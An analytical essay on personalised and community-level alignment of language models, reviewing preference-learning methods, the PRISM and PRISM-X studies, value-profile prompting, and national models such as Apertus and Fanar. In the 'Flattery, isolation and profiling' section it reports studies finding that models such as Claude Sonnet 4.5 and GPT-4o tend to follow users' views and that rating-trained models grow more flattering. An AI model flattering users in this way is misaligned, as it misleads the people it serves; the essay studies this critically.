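Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that models should learn what each person prefers. Training on pooled preferences, on this view, serves an average user who may not exist. Someone with minority preferences on formality, level of detail and style gets a model that fits none of them.

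Gârbacea's main claim is that personalisation is a Pareto improvement: people with minority preferences get much better answers and nobody else gets worse ones. This is plausible for the roast, since 40% of users could have the harsh version while the other 60% kept the gentle tease. But it assumes that the system's guesses about people are accurate enough not to make their answers worse, and that users don't mind what other users receive. Gârbacea doesn't measure how each group fares. The paper cites average gains of 15–30% on a benchmark of personalised writing tasks, but some people could still have received worse answers.

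### A shared score and a personal one

Training a reward model from scratch for every user would take thousands of comparisons per person. Researchers avoid this by learning a few base rewards from many people's choices, and then estimating only how much weight each user gives to each base reward. With J base rewards, written φ, user i's reward for answer y to prompt x is

rᵢ(x, y) = λᵢ₁φ₁(x, y) + λᵢ₂φ₂(x, y) + … + λᵢJφJ(x, y).

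The list of weights λᵢ is the user's preference vector. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, split it into a part that everyone shares and a deviation δᵢ that belongs to the user:

λᵢ = shared weights + δᵢ.

Setting every deviation to zero gives an ordinary reward model for the whole population, so researchers can measure how much the personal part adds.

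Suppose one base reward measures harshness. The gentle tease scores 1 on it, the harsh roast scores 3, and the two are equal on everything else. A shared weight of −0.2 puts the tease ahead by 0.4, which corresponds to about 60% of raters preferring it. If the user's deviation from the shared weight is +1.2, her weight is +1. The harsh roast then leads by 2, and the model predicts that she will choose it with probability exp(2) / [1 + exp(2)], or 88%.

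This works only if weights can be negative as well as positive. *LoRe* (2025) describes an earlier method that also needs only a list of weights for each new user but does not allow negative ones. With harshness as its only base reward, that method could not represent both people who enjoy harsh jokes and people who hate them.

### From fifteen choices to a different answer

In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) begin with a table of which answer each person chose from each pair, with several people judging the same pairs. They look for the few underlying patterns that best reproduce the table and refine these into base rewards.

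A new user then chooses between pairs of answers. The base rewards stay fixed, and the system looks for the weights that make her choices most probable, minus a penalty of β/2 times the sum of the squared weights. The penalty stops the system from drawing extreme conclusions from a handful of clicks. Suppose she sees five pairs that differ by one point of harshness and picks the harsher answer four times. Without the penalty, her weight would be ln(4), or 1.39, and the model would expect her to pick the harsher answer 80% of the time. With β = 1, her weight λ has to satisfy

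4 − 5 / [1 + exp(−λ)] = λ,

which gives 0.68 and a prediction of 66%. If she picked the harsher answer 40 times out of 50, her weight would rise to 1.24, because the penalty matters less as evidence accumulates.

To save her time, the system next shows her the pair whose result it can predict least confidently. Fifteen pairs chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones. The system can then use her weights without retraining the language model. For example, the model can write several answers, and the system returns the one with the highest reward for her.

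Shenfeld and colleagues tested the method on 28 volunteers, who each judged 30 pairs of answers. The first 15 choices set the volunteer's weights. In the other 15 pairs, one answer was GPT-4o's default and the other was a version of it adapted to the volunteer. Volunteers preferred the adapted version 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%.

This is a good result from so few choices, but it does not isolate the effect of personalisation. Nobody compared the adapted answers with answers adapted to a different volunteer, so some of the gain could come from changes that most people would like. The base rewards also came from simulated users who differed in traits such as preferred answer length, and a system can learn that preference without learning anything about a person's ethics.

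### What real people's choices have shown

To test on real disagreements, researchers often use *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024). It contains 8,011 conversations between 21 language models and 1,500 people from 75 countries. Participants described their background and values, wrote instructions for how an AI should behave, and talked to the models about subjects they chose, including some that divide people in their country. They rated the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

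PRISM links every rating to a person, which shows whose feedback a model would learn from. Participants with different backgrounds tended to raise somewhat different topics, so the choice of raters affects which questions a model gets feedback on, as well as which answers are preferred. The researchers recruited 300 people in the United States and 300 in the United Kingdom to match census data, and ran separate studies in 33 other countries. But the US and UK samples make up 40% of all participants, everyone wrote in English, and participants were disproportionately White, Western and educated.

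Participants also disagreed about whether they wanted a model to share their values. Their ratings of how important this was averaged 54 out of 100 and varied widely, whereas the average ratings for factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness were all between 86 and 89.

Two years later, 530 of these participants returned for an experiment reported in *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Each talked to four versions of Llama, Meta's language model, without knowing which was which. The first was a small model in its original form. The second was the same model after further training on everyone's earlier ratings. The third had the same training plus a short code for each participant, adjusted during training to fit that person. The fourth, which was a larger Llama model for some participants, received a description of the participant in its prompt.

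| Version | Chosen as best first answer | Average rating compared with the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled ratings plus a personal code | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled ratings only | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Original model | 22.0% | 0 |
| Description of the participant in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

The personal code added only about 1.5 points to ratings on a scale from 0 to 100. Three quarters of the improvement came from learning what participants liked in general. The version with a description in its prompt did worse than the original, largely because its answers were shorter. Personalisation can therefore leave people worse off, contrary to the promise that nobody would lose from it.

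Eldagla and colleagues fitted their divided reward to PRISM and to the dataset that Zhang and colleagues collected in five countries. A user's own weights predicted her choices no better than another user's did. When the system had only five choices from a new user, adjusting to those choices made its predictions 1.2 percentage points worse than using the shared weights alone.

The method can detect personal preferences when they are strong. With simulated users who had opposing tastes, a user's own weights were 40 percentage points more accurate than another user's. When the researchers planted two opposing preferences in the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. But they acknowledge that real preferences may be weaker or take a form that the method misses, and that PRISM contains few choices per person.

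One possible explanation is that people's ethical differences are limited to particular issues. Someone may agree with most people about what makes a good recipe or a clear explanation but disagree sharply about abortion, so weights learned from all her conversations would mostly reflect the agreement. These results are a reason to doubt that a few general choices can reveal a person's ethics, but they do not show that people's ethics are alike. An explicit instruction may often be more useful than inferred preferences, because a user who asks for a harsh roast has already said what she wants and the model does not need to guess.

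### Asking about values directly

*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) starts from a questionnaire instead of choices between answers. The 57 questions measure how important a person finds each of 19 values, such as tradition, achievement and concern for others. Scores are relative to the person's own average, so a negative score means she considers that value less important than her average.

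For each request, a language model rates each value as irrelevant (0), partly relevant (0.5) or central (1). The system multiplies these ratings by the user's scores and picks the two values with the highest products. For example, the newly married woman whose husband and family want her to give up her career might score 1.0 on independence, 0.8 on achievement and −0.9 on tradition. If the relevance ratings are 1, 0.5 and 1, the products are 1.0, 0.4 and −0.9. The system would then prompt the model to give advice that reflects independence and achievement, and to give tradition less weight.

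Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested this with 152 profiles from a survey of Americans and about 1,500 invented dilemmas, some of which they held back for the test. Language models judged which values each answer expressed and how well it was reasoned. The table shows how closely the expressed values matched the user's priorities in rank order, with 1 being a perfect match.

| What the model had to go on | Match with user's priorities | Reasoning (1–5) |
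|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.13 | 4.0 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.13 | 4.0 |
| The whole value profile | 0.29 | 3.6 |
| Relevant values only | 0.37 | 3.8 |
| Relevant values, plus training for each value | 0.52 | 3.4 |

Demographic details were almost useless, which fits the poor results of guessing people's beliefs from their background. Selecting the relevant values worked better than supplying all 19. But when the prompt named the relevant values, human readers' ratings of how strongly the answers expressed those values rose only from 4.44 to 4.62 on a scale of 1 to 6. The study did not measure whether users preferred the advice. In the original PRISM study, Kirk and colleagues had found that what people said mattered to them was only weakly related to the reasons they gave for choosing particular answers.

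The improvement was uneven. Models expressed concern for others more easily than ambition, power or status, probably because earlier training had led them to give cautious, kind answers. People who put achievement first got better-matched answers than before, but the match was still worse than for people whose values resembled the model's defaults.

Training affects how well a model can serve people on the less favoured side of a conflict. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences*, trained a small model to answer dilemmas according to a stated preference, such as taking or avoiding risks. After ordinary training on one side of each conflict, the model picked the right option 85% of the time for that side but 35% for the other. When they used their own method to train it on both sides together, the figures were 88% and 82%. A developer who wants personalisation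 to work for minorities therefore has to include their side in the training data, even if most users never ask for it.

### Several answers instead of a profile

A developer can also serve people with different preferences without knowing anything about them, by offering several answers and letting each user pick. Suppose three groups of equal size rank three answers as follows:

- Group A: 1, 2, 3.
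- Group B: 2, 3, 1.
- Group C: 3, 1, 2.

If the model always gives answer 1, groups B and C would both prefer answer 3. Answers 2 and 3, given alone, each lose to another answer by two to one as well. If the model offers answers 1 and 2 together, only group C prefers the missing answer, so at least two thirds of people have an option they like as much as any other answer. If it offers all three, everyone gets their favourite.

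Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, proved that something similar is possible for any population. For every number k, there is a way to draw k answers at random so that, for any rival answer, on average at least k/(k + 1) of people find one of the k at least as good as the rival. This share is half for one answer, two thirds for two, and 90% for nine.

The proof uses a game with k + 1 players. Each player picks a set of probabilities for the possible answers, and the game draws one answer from each set. A player wins when a randomly chosen user likes that player's answer better than all the others. This game has an equilibrium in which all players use the same probabilities and none can gain by changing them. At most one player can win, so each wins with probability at most 1/(k + 1). If a rival answer could beat k draws more often than that, a player would gain by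 switching to it, so no such rival exists. On average, therefore, at least k/(k + 1) of users like at least one of the k drawn answers as much as any given rival.

No method can guarantee more in general. Suppose every possible ranking is equally common, and compare the k answers on offer with one rival that is not. Each of these k + 1 answers is equally likely to be a person's favourite among them, so exactly 1/(k + 1) of people prefer the rival to all k answers on offer.

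Drawing more answers from an ordinary model does not have the same effect. Nash learning from human feedback, the method that approximates a maximal lottery, would always produce the gentle tease when 60% of raters prefer it, so a user who asked for ten roasts would get ten gentle ones. When there are two possible answers, Cai and Zheng's method must sometimes produce the minority's favorite if more than a third of people like it best.

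The guarantee is an average over people and random draws, so it does not apply to each individual. With two answers, the third of people who prefer the rival could be the same people on every question. Higher guarantees soon become impractical, since 99% takes 99 answers. Cai and Zheng suggest that a second model could pick for the user based on her characteristics and past behaviour, but this requires the user profile that offering several answers had avoided. Showing several answers also exposes users to some meant for other people. Someone who finds harsh jokes degrading may object to seeing one, even next to a gentle one.

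### Flattery, isolation and profiling

An assistant that learns what a user likes may learn to agree with her. In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) note that such a system can look pluralistic because it expresses many views across all its conversations, even though each user hears only her own. They want assistants to point out reasonable disagreement, and to change position when a user offers a reason but not when she is merely annoyed. In their small test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o tended to follow users' views and did poorly at revising their positions on principled grounds.

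However, pooled training encourages flattery too. In PRISM-X, both versions trained on participants' ratings were more flattering than the original model, by half a point on a ten-point scale, and acted more like a friend. Participants gave this behavior higher ratings. Personal weights could still make flattery worse for some people, because those who reward it most would get the most of it. A developer can reduce this risk by treating a user's wishes about her own life differently from her beliefs about the world. For example, the harsh roast respects the user's wish without flattering her.

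Gârbacea accepts that personalised assistants could isolate people from other views, or make their present values so comfortable that they never reconsider them. Critics have raised part of this worry about recommender systems, such as those that choose people's news. Gârbacea also cites evidence of the opposite danger from shared models. Nearly 70% more essays stayed neutral on contested questions when people had used language models extensively. Gârbacea proposes personalising assistants while still exposing users to other views. This makes sense when someone asks about a political dispute, but it would be intrusive for an assistant to challenge a user's taste in jokes every time she asked for one.

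A system that keeps a profile of each user can infer a person's politics, health or sexual orientation from harmless-looking preferences. Poole and Jahanbakhsh warn that advice matched to someone's values is probably also more persuasive, so a profile that helps an assistant advise her could also help a company or a campaign influence her. They think no change to the method can allow the first use and prevent the second.

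Gârbacea replies that imposing majority preferences on everyone is also manipulation. This is unconvincing, because a standard answer may suit a user badly, but it does not exploit what a company knows about their weaknesses. Gârbacea has a better response, which is to let users see, correct and delete what the system has learned. People also seem to care how a system learns about them. On average, participants in PRISM-X rated the acceptability of methods that ask for their preferences at 74 out of 100, compared with 53 for methods that infer them from sources such as chat history or psychological traits.

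Some practical objections have become weaker. In PRISM-X, the personal code took up ten tokens (short pieces of text) in the model's input, while the written descriptions took up 175 to 581, so the computation required is unlikely to be a decisive objection. People's wishes also seem stable enough to learn. When the returning participants saw the instructions they had written two years earlier, 92% said that these still reflected their preferences.

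### Limits on what users can personalise

Hardly anyone proposes that users should be able to personalise everything. In 2023 Hannah Rose Kirk, who also led the PRISM studies, and her colleagues proposed "personalisation within bounds", in which national and international rules and the developer's own policies limit what individual users can change. Gârbacea divides the territory by subject:

| Treatment | Examples |
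|---|---|
| Personalise freely | Tone, length, format, level of expertise |
| Personalise with safeguards | Moral and political questions, sensitive content, vulnerable users |
| Keep the same for everyone | Factual accuracy, safety information, content that harms others |

The reason for this division, which is close to Mill's, is that users may decide about things that mainly affect themselves. It works well for the roast, which is mostly a matter of tone. But many private ethical preferences fall into the middle category, where the answer depends on the safeguards. Gârbacea's explanation of the last category also includes content that could harm users themselves. That would let the authority in charge restrict private choices for the user's own good, as OpenAI's rules on explicit fiction arguably do.

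Gârbacea wants people to set the limits through open deliberation and to be able to challenge them. This would give the limits more legitimacy than a company's private decision, but a majority that disliked harsh humour could still move it from the first category to the last. Users would be better protected if anyone who wanted to restrict a private choice had to identify who that choice would harm.

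### When users care what others receive

Modeling each user's preferences more accurately does not settle what an AI system should do when one person's choice affects someone else. If a user wants help harassing a colleague, how much she wants it is irrelevant. The same is true of a car owner who would sacrifice three pedestrians. Such cases need a common rule, and the people who may be harmed have a claim to a say in it.

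Personalisation also cannot satisfy preferences about what other people's assistants do. It can even create a conflict that a uniform model would not have, as with Ruth and Leo, who both prefer to swap settings. This further limits Gârbacea's claim of a Pareto improvement. If some people in the majority object to anyone receiving harsh jokes, they are worse off by their own standards when the minority gets them. A defender of personalisation has to say that this loss should not count, and Dworkin's argument about external preferences offers a reason. But that is a moral judgement about whose preferences matter, which cannot be derived from a reward model.

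In *Personal Universes* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy proposed an extreme form of personalisation, in which future superintelligent systems would give each person a simulated universe that adapts to that person's values. People would not have to share a world, so nobody would need to combine their preferences. The other inhabitants of each universe could be characters without consciousness, which would let a user be a king or a villain without hurting anyone.

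Yampolskiy lists several problems with this, including the psychological effects of living in a "fake" world and the need for some system to secure the physical world and divide its resources. He claims the arrangement would be better for everybody except people who want others to be less well served. Prude, for example, would still know that somewhere Lewd was reading his book. Yampolskiy would let people who want real company share a universe if they can agree on a set of values for it, but that universe would fit each of them less well. He recommends giving them the option of a "divorce".

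## Models built for one community

Narrow alignment aims to fit a model to the values of one specified group, rather than to everybody or to a single person. Mishra argued that no model can suit all users, and recommended as a practical response that developers build a family of models for particular tasks and groups. Researchers in Switzerland and Qatar have since trained models on principles meant to reflect the values of a country or region. Such a model can free people from the judgements of outsiders, but a member who disagrees with her own community may face a larger majority than before.

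### What a smaller group changes

Mishra cautioned that a group's model fits only the values somebody names during training. Developers who train a classroom assistant to avoid language its users consider racist cannot expect it to suit the same users on gender, nationality or politics if nobody raised those subjects. If developers do raise them, the number of models grows quickly. Ten subjects with two positions on each give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and people who share a position on one subject may disagree about the other nine.

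Habib, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Mission Impossible*, make a more general case against universal alignment. Their proof represents each group by the answers it finds morally acceptable in a given situation, and does not let a model avoid the problem by refusing to answer. They conclude that when groups judge the same act in opposite ways, no single policy can satisfy them all. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) had already stated that it was very likely that no single AI could be fully aligned with any two people.

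Suppose a secular community and a religious one both use a model, and somebody asks it whether sex before marriage is acceptable.

| Answer | Secular community | Religious community |
|---|---|---|
| It is a personal choice | Accepts | Rejects |
| It is wrong | Rejects | Accepts |
| It is wrong unless the couple are engaged | Rejects | Rejects |
| Traditions differ, and this is what each teaches | Accepts | Accepts |

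If the model can give only the first two answers, it has to disappoint one community. The third answer is a compromise that suits neither. But if both communities accept the fourth, the model can satisfy both. Habib and colleagues formally assume only that the groups disagree about some answer, but their impossibility conclusion requires that no answer is acceptable to both. The religious community might well reject the fourth answer too, because it presents a commandment as one opinion among several. Whether a single policy can satisfy both groups therefore depends on the question and on how much each group demands.

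Habib and colleagues also consider groups that accept answers to different degrees. Suppose each group gives its own favourite answer a value of 1 and every other group's favourite 0.1, and is satisfied if the average value of the model's answers is at least 0.5. If a model serves N groups and picks among their favourites with equal probability, the average for each group is

[1 + 0.1(N − 1)] / N.

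This is 0.55 with two groups, which satisfies both, but it falls to 0.40 with three, which satisfies none. Adding the third group has this effect only because the model chooses its answer at random. If it always gave one group's favourite answer, that group would be completely satisfied. The calculation shows how much satisfaction is lost when a model treats groups equally but ignores who is asking, so it supports personalisation as much as it supports community models.

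Sen's theorem gives narrow alignment less support than Mishra supposed. It applies to any two people with protected spheres, so it holds even within a single parish. A smaller group helps only if its members' preferences conflict less, or if they do not mind what the others choose. Members of a close community may mind more than strangers do. For example, a believer may care a great deal about what her cousin's assistant says about sex, even if she is indifferent to what an atheist stranger's assistant says about it.

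Unanimity is also more common in small groups, and the Pareto condition applies only when everyone agrees. Suppose each person independently has a 99% chance of sharing a particular wish about other people's assistants. Ten people will all share it about 90% of the time, but a thousand people only about 0.004% of the time. The conflict that Sen described could therefore arise more often in a small, like-minded group than in a large, mixed population.

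Serving a smaller group can reduce ordinary disagreement if people disagree mainly between communities and not within them. In one of the earlier examples, 90% of one community and 30% of another of equal size preferred the gentle tease to the harsh roast. A single model that always gives the tease satisfies 60% of all users. Separate models that follow each community's majority satisfy 90% and 70%, or 80% overall. But if 62% and 58% prefer the tease, both models give it and overall satisfaction stays at 60%. Countries often resemble the second case, since Zhang and colleagues found wide variation within all five they studied. In either case, users who could choose for themselves would all get what they want, so the best arguments for community models must rest on something other than private preferences.

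### Reasons to let communities decide

One such argument is self-government. Communities already run schools, congregations and online forums by their own rules, and many people value having a say in those rules even when an outsider might have written better ones. If a foreign company decides how an AI tutor in a village school discusses religion or history, the village has lost some control over its own affairs. This argument is strongest for systems that members use together and much weaker for questions that one member asks in private.

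Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend tying an AI system's norms to its role instead of to a community. They argue that a person's preferences change and depend on context, so even a single user's preferences are a poor target for a system with a broad range of uses. They also object that adding up preferences confuses what people want, all things considered, with their judgement about a particular norm. For example, a patient may want her clinic's assistant to tell her she is healthy and still think it should report her test results accurately.

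Matching models to roles makes it easier to serve people who belong to several communities. A Catholic nurse can use a model that follows the norms of nursing at work and, for questions of doctrine, one such as Magisterium AI, which answers from Church documents, so she does not need a model trained for Catholic nurses. *Ethical Reasoning over Moral Alignment* (2023) proposes a similar separation at the technical level, keeping the underlying model neutral and adding an ethical policy, a ranked set of moral principles, for each application or user. For example, a policy of ending any rude conversation might suit a shop but would be dangerous on a crisis line. A completely neutral model is probably unattainable, because developers have to choose its training data, but a policy added later is easier to inspect and replace than values spread through the whole model.

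In *Societal and technological progress*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) criticise what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the assumption that rational people with enough time and information, and without bias or coercion, would eventually agree on a single ethics. Coherent extrapolated volition, which Eliezer Yudkowsky described in 2004, relies on this assumption. Under this proposal, an AI would do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together.

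Leibo and colleagues compare the axiom to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which geometers can replace to get a different but consistent geometry. Leibo and colleagues replace their axiom with the assumption that disagreement will last, citing evidence that some disagreements persist despite more education, information and time to think. People with incompatible values can live together because courts, legislatures and habits of compromise keep their conflicts from becoming violent. For example, legislators from opposing parties can pass laws without sharing values as long as they follow the legislature's rules. On this view, developers should ask how people can live together instead of looking for a single set of human values.

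The practical proposal is a range of specialised systems governed by overlapping authorities, from users and app developers to platforms and regulators. Communities could shape the norms of the systems they use, within limits set by the wider society. Leibo and colleagues argue that this arrangement would also make assistants more useful. A model without information about whether it is being used in a quiet library or a busy casino has to behave in a way that suits the library. A joke that is fine from a comedy-writing assistant would be out of place in technical support, even if the same model runs both.

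This is a good case for having many systems, whether or not people could agree in some ideal future. It is a weaker case for letting a community overrule its members. Leibo and colleagues observe that a society can be stable when many people only act as if they accept its rules, because of coercion, self-interest or habit. Their compliance may be enough to keep the peace, but these people can include dissenters who keep quiet out of fear.

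In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want assistants to help people flourish, but recognise that such help could become paternalistic. As a safeguard, they propose that "individual users and communities" keep the ability to decide what a system aims for. They distinguish guidance that users have authorised from goals that others define for them. When a user and her community want different things, this distinction favours the user, because her community's consent does not count as her own.

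### Apertus and the Swiss AI Charter

The Swiss AI Initiative released Apertus, an open model, in 2025. According to *Apertus* (2025), the researchers used an existing reward model to train it on ordinary subjects, and wrote a Swiss AI Charter for training on moral, political and cultural controversies. The charter's 11 articles draw on constitutional values such as neutrality, consensus-building, federalism and respect for cultural diversity.

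A second language model, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, was given the charter and rated answers from 1 to 9 by how well they followed it. The researchers then compared each answer's rating with those of ten other answers Apertus had produced for the same prompt. The answer's reward was the share of those ten that scored no higher, so one that equalled or beat eight of them got 0.8. Training made answers with higher rewards more likely.

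The researchers also surveyed 163 Swiss residents, about 88% of whom passed an attention check. Respondents read each article and said whether chatbots should follow it. Among those who took a side, average agreement was 97.3%. The least popular article, on not giving licensed professional advice, had 92.6% agreement.

The support is strong, but few people anywhere would reject principles such as writing clear, accurate and useful answers. Since all the respondents lived in Switzerland, the survey cannot show that the principles are distinctively Swiss. When respondents ranked the articles by importance, they put verified facts and sound reasoning first. They ranked the article on collective decision-making, perhaps the closest to Switzerland's political traditions, among the lowest.

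The respondents judged only the charter's articles, and the researchers used Qwen3-32B to decide what the charter required of each answer. To test this judge, the researchers had Qwen3-32B make a good answer worse in several steps and checked whether the scores fell accordingly. This shows whether the judge can recognise a bad answer, but not whether Swiss readers would agree with its verdict on assisted dying or immigration.

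A national model also doesn't necessarily know its country best. On a test of knowledge about Switzerland, the larger Apertus assistant answered 67.2% of questions correctly, while Meta's Llama 3.3 answered 74.3%. The Apertus score was the highest among models released with their data and code. Openness may matter more for self-government than local knowledge, because Swiss citizens can read the charter, examine how the researchers applied it and train a different version, which they cannot do with most commercial assistants.

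### Fanar and Arab norms

Qatar's Ministry of Communications and Information Technology sponsored Fanar, an Arabic-centred platform, to enable "sovereign AI technology development" (*Fanar*, 2025). Arabic has over 400 million speakers but accounts for only about 0.5% of text on the web, so general models have little Arabic to learn from. According to *Fanar 2.0* (Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), the Qatar Computing Research Institute built and runs every component, which allows it to align the system with national values. However, the institute made the main language model by further training Google's Gemma 3 on about 120 billion tokens of text.

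The platform separates some roles in the way that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend. One component, Fanar-Sadiq, sends religious questions to specialised parts of the system, such as those for Islamic law, the text of the Quran and calculating obligatory alms. Another, FanarGuard, is a filter that rates the platform's answers from 1 to 5 on both harmlessness and cultural alignment.

To build the filter described in *FanarGuard*, Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar (2025) started with answers that Fanar's users had flagged as conflicting with Arab norms. They sorted these into subjects such as family, gender roles, religion and politics, then added more. Language models wrote questions on these subjects and answered them, with instructions to follow Arab and Middle Eastern norms for some and Western norms for others. A panel of language models scored the results. In all, they trained the filter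 on about 468,000 question-answer pairs.

This method is biased towards strictness in two ways. First, users flag answers that offend them but have no reason to flag answers they like. If 50 users object to an answer about divorce and 400 find it helpful, the log of complaints contains only the 50. Second, Fatehkia and colleagues averaged the judges' scores for harmlessness but used the lowest score for cultural alignment. If four judges score an answer 5, 4, 4 and 2 for cultural alignment, the average is 3.75 but the lowest score is 2, so the answer fails a cut-off of 3 that it would have passed on average. Whoever deploys the filter can move the cut-off, though individual users may not be able to.

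Abbas and colleagues give examples of answers that are safe but culturally misaligned. One is a recipe for a Caribbean cake soaked in rum. Another describes consensual sex before marriage as a personal choice. A third tells a user whose parents disapprove of the user's way of life that keeping away from them is all right if it protects the user's mental health. The last two concern private ethical preferences. A secular Arabic speaker might welcome both answers, but the filter learns to count them as faults.

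Fatehkia and colleagues say they did not try to capture differences among Arabic-speaking communities. They looked for norms that are widely recognised in Arab societies and contrast sharply with Western views. Their human raters still disagreed with each other, by an average of 0.80 points on a five-point scale across 1,448 answers. The filter's scores differed from the human ratings by about the same amount, 0.79 points, so it imitates a typical rater well.

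The platform's training appears to have changed the model's conversational manner more than its cultural knowledge. On a test of culturally appropriate conversation in Arabic, Fanar scored 4.32, the highest of ten models, while Google's own assistant version of Gemma 3 scored 3.34. On a test of knowledge about Arab culture, Fanar scored 72.7%, only two points more than Gemma and two points less than Llama 3.3. These results suggest that a local model can have a better manner and be better at avoiding offence, but they do not show how well it serves Arabic speakers who dissent from the norms.

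### A general model that consults community models

Developers do not have to choose between one general model and many separate ones. In *Modular Pluralism* (2024), Feng, Sorensen and colleagues connected a large general model to a set of smaller models, each trained on text from a particular community. The system can use them in three ways, which correspond to the three forms of pluralistic alignment:

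- For an Overton-pluralistic answer, each community model comments on the question and the general model summarises the comments.
- For a steerable answer, the general model picks the comment that best fits the perspective the user asked for, and bases its reply on it.
- For a distributional answer, the system combines the communities' likely answers, weighted by the size of each community.

In the roast example, equal weights for the two communities would give the gentle tease (90% + 30%) / 2 = 60% of the time, while steering would base each user's response on the community she chose. Feng and colleagues tested the method with six general models on six tasks and found that it improved all three forms of pluralism. The general models' responses were mostly faithful to what the community models supplied. Developers can therefore serve a neglected community by adding a small model, without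 retraining the large one.

Modular pluralism suits people with several memberships, because the same user can consult different communities on different subjects. But it represents each community by whatever text its members have published, so those who write little, or are afraid to, have little influence. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish what a model should do about disagreement from whose judgements count, and modular pluralism mostly addresses the first. Somebody still has to decide which communities get a model and how much weight each receives. Habib and colleagues also propose experts for each group, with an adjudicator that detects conflicts and respects vetoes. Vetoes protect small groups, but if every group has one, they may rule out every answer.

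### Dissenters within the group

The most serious objection to narrow alignment is that it can leave minorities inside the community with less influence. In the example, people who enjoy harsh roasts make up 40% of the combined population but only 10% of the first community. If that community gets its own model, they become a much smaller minority among the people who decide what it says. The same can happen, with far more serious consequences, to a gay teenager in a conservative church or a religious student at a secular school.

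A defender of community models can reply that the community should set only the default, which members may change in their private conversations. This is a good reply, and it fits self-government, since a congregation can run its own services without deciding what its members read at home. But the defender then concedes that the community has no special authority over private ethical preferences. A community that forbids such changes claims a power over its members that the case for self-government does not justify.

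Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should not train models to adopt a local majority's values merely because they are local. About 30% of adults worldwide believe that raising a child properly requires physical punishment. Sixty-seven countries criminalise consensual sex between people of the same sex, and in surveys, majorities in much of Africa and the Middle East reject homosexuality. A model trained to adopt those majorities' values might treat same-sex attraction as an illness. Kazeev and Phan say that a system which reproduces every group's prejudices offers a choice of biases.

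Some of their other evidence is weaker. They report that about nine in ten people in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt say it is common to get a job through personal connections, and that 68% of Europeans say bribery and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services. These answers describe what people think happens, and many respondents may disapprove of it. A more relevant finding is that fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon say taking a bribe at work is never justifiable.

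Kazeev and Phan propose minimum standards that no community may lower. A model should aim for competence, meaning that it solves the user's problem, and it must be accurate, honest and lawful. Beyond these standards, it can adapt to local conventions and to reasonable differences, such as how much weight to give family duty. Critics object that the standards come from a particular Western tradition. Kazeev and Phan accept that any defence of them draws on some tradition, but reply that each standard depends on something other than popular opinion, as accuracy depends on the facts.

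The floor would stop a model from telling a gay user that being gay is a disease, because that is false. It gives him less protection against advice that contains no factual error. A model could tell him truthfully that his family expects him to marry a woman, and recommend that he do so for their sake. That advice could be accurate, honest and lawful, and whether it is competent depends on whose goals count. To protect him from it, the floor would also need something like Mill's harm principle.

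### Who speaks for the group, and who can leave it

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, recommends asking whether a system is "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost". He distinguishes the people on whose behalf a system works, such as users and the company, from everyone it affects, and notes that the most affected people often have the least power to correct it. The same problem can arise within a community. Clergy, ministries and researchers are easier to consult than people who have stopped attending, and a model built on the advice of those easier to consult may reflect what leaders wish the community believed.

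The danger is greater when a state defines the values of its people. The technique that trained Apertus to follow a charter could also train a model to adopt a government's view of its own history. Kazeev and Phan note that some governments require models to endorse particular claims, so developers must either obey or leave the market. They distinguish these orders from laws that only require a model to leave something out. Under such laws, the developer can usually comply narrowly and tell users what kind of information is missing.

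Defenders of national models reply that foreign companies also define people's values, and that citizens cannot vote those companies out. This argument is fair for a democratic state that publishes its principles and lets courts and journalists challenge them, but weak for a government that allows no opposition. Under such a government, a national model could leave citizens with less freedom than a foreign one, even if it suited their language and manners better.

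Much depends on whether people can switch to another model. Someone who dislikes her church's chatbot can easily switch if she knows of another one and nobody punishes her for using it. Switching is harder if a school requires the community's model or a state blocks the alternatives.

Even when leaving is easy, the right to leave protects individuals better than it protects minorities who want to stay, because dissenters who leave weaken the position of those who remain. Suppose 30 of a community's 100 members want to relax a rule, and 20 of them leave. Support for the rule rises from 70% to 87.5%, although nobody has changed their mind. A procedure that requires 85% agreement would now adopt the rule, and the ten remaining dissenters would have less chance of changing it.

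### Outsiders and common ground

Some decisions that a community makes through its model affect people outside it. Leibo and colleagues argue that groups often have legitimate reasons to press their norms on others. Their examples include environmental groups that lobby for regulations, indigenous communities that require developers to negotiate under traditional land rules, and a religious baker who refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding. They want society to manage such claims instead of simply rejecting them.

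Settling a claim by outsiders against a community requires an authority that does not belong to only one side. If a housing association chose tenants using a model trained on its members' values, applicants could lose a home because of values they had no part in setting. The members' agreement with one another would not settle the applicants' claim. Self-government gives members authority over their shared affairs, but rules on discrimination have to come from an institution that also answers to the applicants.

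Separate models could also leave communities with less in common. People who get different accounts of the same vaccine will find it hard to agree on health policy, and people who hear only their own side's moral arguments may come to think the other side has none. Leibo and colleagues argue that standards of evidence are cultural norms too and reject a sharp line between fact and opinion, so they accept more variation here than Kazeev and Phan do. They are right that communities trust different authorities, and an assistant may have to explain the same finding in different ways. But whether a vaccine prevents a disease does not depend on who asks, and a parent who gets the wrong answer may make a decision that harms her child.

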